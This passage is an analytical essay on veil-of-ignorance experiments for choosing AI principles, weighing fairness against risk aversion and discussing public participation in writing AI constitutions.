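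The comparison is also biased towards fairness. Participants explained their choices after seeing how the round had turned out, so some may have given a respectable reason for a choice they had made on other grounds. The coders counted any mention of equality, and the prioritarian principle directs help to the people with the smallest harvests, so a participant who wrote that they wanted a more equal result may just have been describing the option they picked. One participant explained that, without knowing which field they would get, they "might as well make it more fair for everyone". The researchers quote this to show how the veil prompts concern for fairness, but a self-interested participant who wanted to avoid risk could have written the same sentence.

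The test of risk attitudes was less likely to detect an effect, because the researchers measured them with a general questionnaire. People's answers to general questions about risk may not predict how they would gamble with a bonus of up to £1.50, and an imprecise measure of caution will predict choices poorly even when caution is the cause. A fairer test would give participants the same gamble with nobody else involved, as Hörisch did. She concluded that many students favoured equality behind the veil both as insurance and for its own sake.

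Study 4, where the other players were openly bots, comes closest to such a test, and the veil still made participants more likely to choose the prioritarian principle. Insurance easily explains this, but fairness can explain it only if people care somewhat about machines or follow a habit of fairness even when no other person can benefit.

A few people share with machines. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) had 899 Americans choose between ways of dividing money, some with a human and others with a machine. They shared 29.9% of the time with a human, 14.5% with a machine when they weren't told what happened to its earnings, and 9.4% when they knew that nobody received them. Such weak concern for machines is unlikely to account for most of the effect in study 4, but that study's confidence interval is too wide to show whether the effect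 was smaller with bots than with supposed humans.

Talk of fairness still predicted choices in study 4, with an *R*² of 29.8% against 8.9% for attitudes to risk. Weidinger and colleagues call this surprising. People may apply fairness norms out of habit, even to bots. Or they may use the language of fairness to describe a cautious choice, in which case the 51.2% in study 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. But participants behind the veil mentioned fairness less with bots than with supposed humans in study 2, so at least some of the talk seems to have reflected concern for other people.

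Economists who compare choices behind the veil with private gambles have reached different conclusions. In *Risk versus Social Preferences under the Veil of Ignorance* (2012), Frignani and Ponti asked some people to choose between pairs of prizes. One prize in each pair would go to the chooser and the other to a stranger, but the chooser didn't know who would get which. Other people chose between lotteries with the same prizes that affected only themselves. The two groups behaved so similarly that the researchers thought risk aversion alone could explain choices behind the veil.

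Heufer, Shachat and Xu (2018), in *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, show how such an average can mislead. Each of 92 students at Xiamen University made forty decisions behind a veil, dividing money between a rich and a poor position with an equal chance of ending up in either. They also made forty matching decisions about private gambles. On average, they gave 30.26 units to the poor position and 30.38 to the bad outcome of the gamble, so the presence of another person seemed to make no difference. But 24 students consistently gave more to the poor position than to the bad outcome, and 17 gave less, apparently because they cared about the total. These differences cancelled out in the average, and the other 51 students showed no reliable difference. Frignani and Ponti could not have seen this pattern because they used different people for each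 task. In the journal version, Heufer, Shachat and Xu (2025) report that these social preferences were unrelated to attitudes to risk.

Other work is more favourable to the DeepMind researchers' view. Bernasconi, Longo and Maggian, in *When merit breeds luck (or not)*, found that hiding people's relative income made their decisions about redistribution less selfish, even after allowing for their beliefs and attitudes to risk. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked 300 people in the UK to choose between hypothetical distributions of life satisfaction without knowing their own place in them. Participants disliked inequality in society more than risk to themselves, but the questions about personal risk had a medical setting, which may explain part of the difference.

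The combined evidence makes it likely that concerns about both fairness and risk influenced participants' choices in the harvesting game. The 2023 data can't show how much each contributed, and they don't support the conclusion that participants were motivated by fairness rather than risk.

The results on politics are easier to accept, at least as a description. Whether participants behind the veil were liberal or conservative, or on the left or right, barely helped to predict their choices. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that the veil may therefore help people with different political beliefs to agree. But they ran this analysis only on participants behind the veil. If politics predicted choices just as poorly in the control condition, the veil would not explain the agreement. Cooper and colleagues also found that aversion to inequality was unrelated to politics, but their participants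 didn't know their own place either, so their survey also lacks the comparison needed to test the veil's effect.

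## From the experiment to choosing principles for real AI systems, 2023 to 2026

Weidinger and colleagues concluded that the veil has many of the qualities needed in a real procedure for choosing AI principles. It is impartial, and on their reading it makes people think about fairness instead of their own advantage. People also tended to stand by their choices. The researchers value this because developers who align a system with stable preferences won't have to update it as often, and because a preference that survives reflection has more moral authority. Since politics barely predicted the choices, they hope the veil can help political opponents agree. Most people behind the veil wanted the assistant to help the worst-off, and Weidinger and Gabriel therefore told Nautilus that this priority is "a good starting point" for deciding what to build into AI.

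Weidinger and her colleagues claimed less than some of the coverage implied. They acknowledged in the paper that evidence can inform the answer to a normative question but cannot settle it. In the Nautilus interview, Weidinger and Gabriel said that everyone affected by AI should have a say in its principles, and that choosing them requires "democratically legitimate avenues". They and McKee told Dolan that how to run a fair and inclusive process was still an open question.

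The proposed starting point needs more argument than the experiments provide. Rawls meant his principles for the basic structure of society, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute about whether private companies belong to it. Some philosophers include only institutions with legal power to coerce people, which would leave out a company's chatbot. Others include any institution that affects people's lives profoundly enough, and a widely used AI system might qualify. Even if it did, Rawls's principles would apply to the institutions taken together, so a society could satisfy the difference principle through its tax system while its translation software served everyone alike.

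### Numbers against need

In the experiments that Huang and colleagues published in 2019, people behind the veil favoured saving the greater number, which seems to conflict with the 2023 finding that the veil moved people towards helping the worst-off. Both results can be right, because the options in the 2019 experiments differed in how many people they helped, while those in the 2023 harvesting game did not. In the 2019 self-driving car case, someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten people has a 90% chance of surviving if the car swerves and a 10% chance if it doesn't. In study 3 of the 2023 experiments, for example, the assistant mainly helped two of the four players under either principle. Participants behind the veil could therefore expect the same chance of being helped whichever principle they chose, and could compare only how much help players would get and how much they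 needed it.

One person could therefore make both choices consistently. A chooser with logarithmic utility might well prefer the prioritarian principle and would certainly want the car to swerve. An experiment could show whether people care more about how many are helped or how needy they are only if it made them choose between the two. Suppose four players start with 2, 4, 8 and 10 trees, and the assistant can add 3 trees either to the smallest harvest or to each of the other three. A maximin chooser would help the poorest player, because the smallest harvest would then be 4 trees instead of 2. The logarithmic chooser would help the other three, because that gives a geometric mean of 6.7 trees instead of 6.3. None of the 2023 studies offered such a choice.

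Bruno et al. came closer with their study of autonomous vehicles. In their scenario, a car with one passenger is heading for three pedestrians and can make one of three manoeuvres. Participants saw only a number for each manoeuvre and each person's chance of surviving it. The last column, added here, gives the average chance of survival for someone equally likely to be any of the four people.

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Average |
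|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-utilitarian | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 50% |
| Utilitarian | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 74.5% |
| Maximin | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 52% |

The first study had 239 Italian participants, who made the choice three times. Behind a "thick" veil, modelled on Rawls, they saw the percentages without knowing which belonged to the passenger. Behind a "thin" veil, modelled on Harsanyi, they saw the labels but didn't know who they would be. Before the third choice, they learned their role. The researchers expected more participants to choose maximin behind the thick veil, but 33% chose it there and 42% behind the thin veil. In a second study, with 76 participants and a random order, 51% chose maximin behind the thick veil and 57% behind the thin veil, and the difference was no longer significant.

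The maximin choices are hard to explain as ordinary risk aversion. A participant who chose that manoeuvre gave up more than 22 percentage points of their own chance of survival. Since the only outcomes were living and dying, even a very risk-averse person maximizing expected utility would have preferred the better odds. (Bruno et al. describe the maximin option as just below the utilitarian one in expected utility, but on their figures it saves 2.08 people on average, compared with 2.98.) Some participants may have misread the percentages. The others either considered only the worst-placed person, as Rawls expected, or wanted to spread the danger more evenly. The car dilemma separated fairness from ordinary risk aversion better than the harvesting game could, but it was entirely hypothetical.

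The first study also suggests that the veil did more to remove the disagreement between passengers and pedestrians than to make people favour the worst-off. Once participants knew their roles, 44% of passengers and 23% of pedestrians chose maximin, or 33% overall, the same share as behind the thick veil. The larger change was in support for the manoeuvre that protects the passenger, which 28% of passengers chose once they knew their role, compared with 4% and 6% of all participants behind the two veils.

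Bruno et al. also report Martin, Kusev and colleagues' criticism of the 2019 car experiment. A selfish participant with a nine-in-ten chance of being a pedestrian will give the utilitarian answer. Harsanyi's argument is supposed to work this way, but it means that people could favour the greater number without becoming any less selfish.

### Imagining not to know

In the harvesting game, the researchers could keep participants ignorant of their position by waiting to tell them which field they had. But the people affected by real principles for AI already know their position. Someone helping to decide how a medical AI should allocate appointments knows their own age, income and illnesses, and can only imagine not knowing them.

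Many critics of Rawls doubt that people can reason impartially behind a veil of ignorance. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, reviews their arguments and adds a psychological one, that a wealthy person behind a veil still has a lifetime of experience as a wealthy person, and that political loyalties don't disappear when an experimenter asks for impartiality.

An imagined veil can nevertheless reduce bias. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues tested one in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias* (2021), with 414 people in one study and 1,276 in a second. They asked whether doctors short of ventilators should give priority to younger patients, who have more years to live. Older participants tended to oppose this, but they came to favour it when they imagined not knowing their age. Age may be an unusually easy case, though, because older people remember being young, while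 few people have a similar memory of belonging to another race or being born into another class.

Another objection is that hiding people's identities can also hide harms. Neuman cites the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who argued that ideals of impartiality can let a dominant group present its standpoint as universal. The philosopher Charles Mills argued that a theorist who starts by assuming free and equal citizens may fail to recognize institutions built on racial domination. Neuman writes that a person told to forget race may also have to forget what living with racism is like.

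Rawls's defenders can reply that the parties forget only their own race and still know general facts about society, including facts about racism. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice somebody has to give the parties those facts. In the harvesting game, bar charts showed participants everything that mattered to their bonus. People choosing a principle for speech-recognition software might never have heard it fail on an unfamiliar dialect. They might sincerely choose "make as few errors as possible" from behind a veil, and speakers of that dialect would continue to get poor service. To avoid this, the choosers would need to hear from those speakers first.

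### A choice is not consent

People who took no part in a choice have not agreed to it, even if it was well informed and impartial. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised this objection to Rawls in the 1970s, arguing that an agreement people would have made under certain conditions does not bind them as an actual agreement does.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025) explain in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that if developers knew for certain which values were right, they could justify building those values into AI by showing that they were right. That justification isn't available, because reasonable people disagree about which values are correct and whether any are. Supporters of democratic approaches want to replace it with a political justification, in which everyone affected has a say. The veil experiments cannot provide this, since their 2,508 UK participants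 have no authority to choose for everyone else.

Giving people a say also raises problems. One argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, which states that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that the voters judge independently and each is more often right than wrong. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time. But Steingrüber and Baum point out that the theorem assumes a correct answer exists, and uncertainty about whether one does was part of the reason for holding a vote. The theorem could also apply to a panel of ethicists. Steingrüber and Baum lean towards combining expert judgment with public participation.

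Gabriel's later work gives the veil a more modest role. In a talk on *A Matter of Principle?*, his paper with the philosopher Geoff Keeling, Gabriel (2025) argues that developers owe a justification to the people their systems affect, and that following users' intentions or making a system helpful, honest and harmless does not provide one. Gabriel and Keeling want developers to align AI with principles that come from fair processes and can be justified publicly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which Gabriel co-wrote, looks for principles that result from fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse. On this view, the veil can help participants in a real debate notice when they are favouring themselves, but any authority the outcome has comes from the debate and the endorsement.

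This is probably the best reply to the consent objection, and it fits what the researchers told Dolan in 2023, that the veil might aid deliberation. It also means that the most important experiment has not been done, because participants in the harvesting studies never deliberated. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between justifying a norm in one's own head and justifying it to the people affected, who can answer back. The veil studies tested only justification in one's own head.

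People also seem to notice when they have no real part in a decision. In an experiment described in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), one group of participants could not express their views in their own words or see how the process combined everyone's opinions. They called the process hollow.

### Language models as the choosers

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2023 studies, although the researchers made their data and analysis code public. Some researchers have instead put language models behind the veil. According to Neuman, this is appealing because a model has no race, income or childhood to set aside, and it has learned from the writing of people in many different positions. Its answers might therefore combine many points of view, whereas Rawls's parties must reason without their own.

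Dong, Ma and colleagues from the University of California, Los Angeles, tested four open models in a 2025 workshop poster, *Fairness Behind the Veil*. Each model chose a society without being told whether it would be in the high-income or the low-income group.

| Society | High income | Low income | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $10,000 | $55,000 | $31,600 |
| B | $60,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 | $42,400 |
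| C | $50,000 | $35,000 | $42,500 | $41,800 |
| D | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

If the odds are equal, a risk-neutral chooser picks A, a logarithmic chooser picks B and a maximin chooser picks D. All four models avoided A. Microsoft's phi4 consistently chose D, while Google's gemma3 and Alibaba's qwen3 favoured B or C. If a developer let a model choose the principles, the result would therefore depend on the model. It would also depend on the set-up, since Deck and colleagues' AI agents had preferred a guaranteed minimum.

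The poster's other results give reason to doubt that the models were weighing incomes at all. In a second survey, Dong and colleagues added three levels of social mobility, the chance of moving from the low-income group to the high-income one. In society D both groups earn $40,000, so mobility makes no difference to anyone's income. Yet of the 190 times the models chose D, they chose the version with high mobility 145 times, the one with moderate mobility 45 times and the one with low mobility never. They may have been choosing "high mobility" because it sounds attractive.

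A third survey told the models their starting position and let them migrate. In 92 of 100 answers from the high-income group in society A, the model chose to give up a $100,000 income and move to a society where nobody earned more than $60,000. In the harvesting game, by contrast, most people who knew their position chose the principle that helped them. If a model isn't trying to get the best result for itself, a veil has little self-interest to remove, and the model's answers reveal little about how the veil would affect people.

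Neuman proposes better tests that would compare people with base models, which have only learned to predict text, and with models that developers have trained further to behave well. The models would answer with no assigned identity, with an assigned one, and behind veils with and without stated odds. Some questions would involve invented groups, such as the "Orins" and "Belans", so that the models couldn't rely on what they had read about real ones. The abstract refers to data comparing people with both kinds of model, but the draft contains no results. If only the further-trained models favoured the worst-off, that preference would probably have come from the developers, and using such a model to choose principles would be circular.

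Neuman doesn't want models to make final decisions. Models could help people see whose perspective is missing from a debate, but a government that has to consult a community can't do so by asking a model what the community would say.

### How companies choose

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its written principles a constitution. In constitutional AI training, a model learns from the feedback of an AI system that compares answers with such principles. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that this method gives controversial outputs no political legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum reply that constitutional AI is a technique for putting principles into a model and leaves open who writes them, so experts or the public could draft a constitution.

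Anthropic tried the second option in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Saffron Huang, a co-author of the harvesting study, helped lead the work. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. To choose among the statements, the researchers sorted voters into groups with similar opinions and multiplied the groups' levels of support. A statement with 90% support in one group and 20% in another scores 0.18, while one with 60% support in both scores 0.36. This method protects minorities of opinion without putting voters behind a veil of ignorance.

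About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. A model trained on the public version showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on the staff version, and performed about as well on language and mathematics. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, but it didn't adopt the whole document.

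*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that, with few exceptions, current alignment techniques don't allow meaningful public participation. One exception it cites is from 2025, when OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people around the world with its own rules for model behaviour and changed some of the rules.

Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. The constitution mentions veils of ignorance and the golden rule as ideas that can help Claude decide how to act. In Gabriel's original proposal, people, rather than the AI, would use the veil, to choose the AI's principles. Gabriel and Franklin suggest in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* that impartial deliberation could both identify principles for alignment and guide an AI system's own moral reasoning.

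The new constitution relies heavily on the model's judgment, so choosing principles is only part of the problem. Weidinger and colleagues had argued that a principle can combine different values and so avoid further trade-offs. That was true in the harvesting game, where each principle determined which players the assistant would help, but a chatbot told to help the most disadvantaged would have to work out who they were from a few lines of text. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites evidence that principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of the cases in the data developers use to train models on human preferences. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* finds the same difficulty in projects that answered OpenAI's call for democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Most of the teams tried to produce general principles, but it is often unclear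 whether a system is upholding a principle, or what it should do when two principles conflict.

Researchers have also begun asking people to judge whole constitutions. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), participants compared a constitution based on people's stated reasons and values with one inferred from their choices between answers. They preferred the first, both for their own use and for governing AI more widely. The judgment about wider governance involves thinking beyond oneself, but participants made it knowing who they were, without a veil of ignorance.
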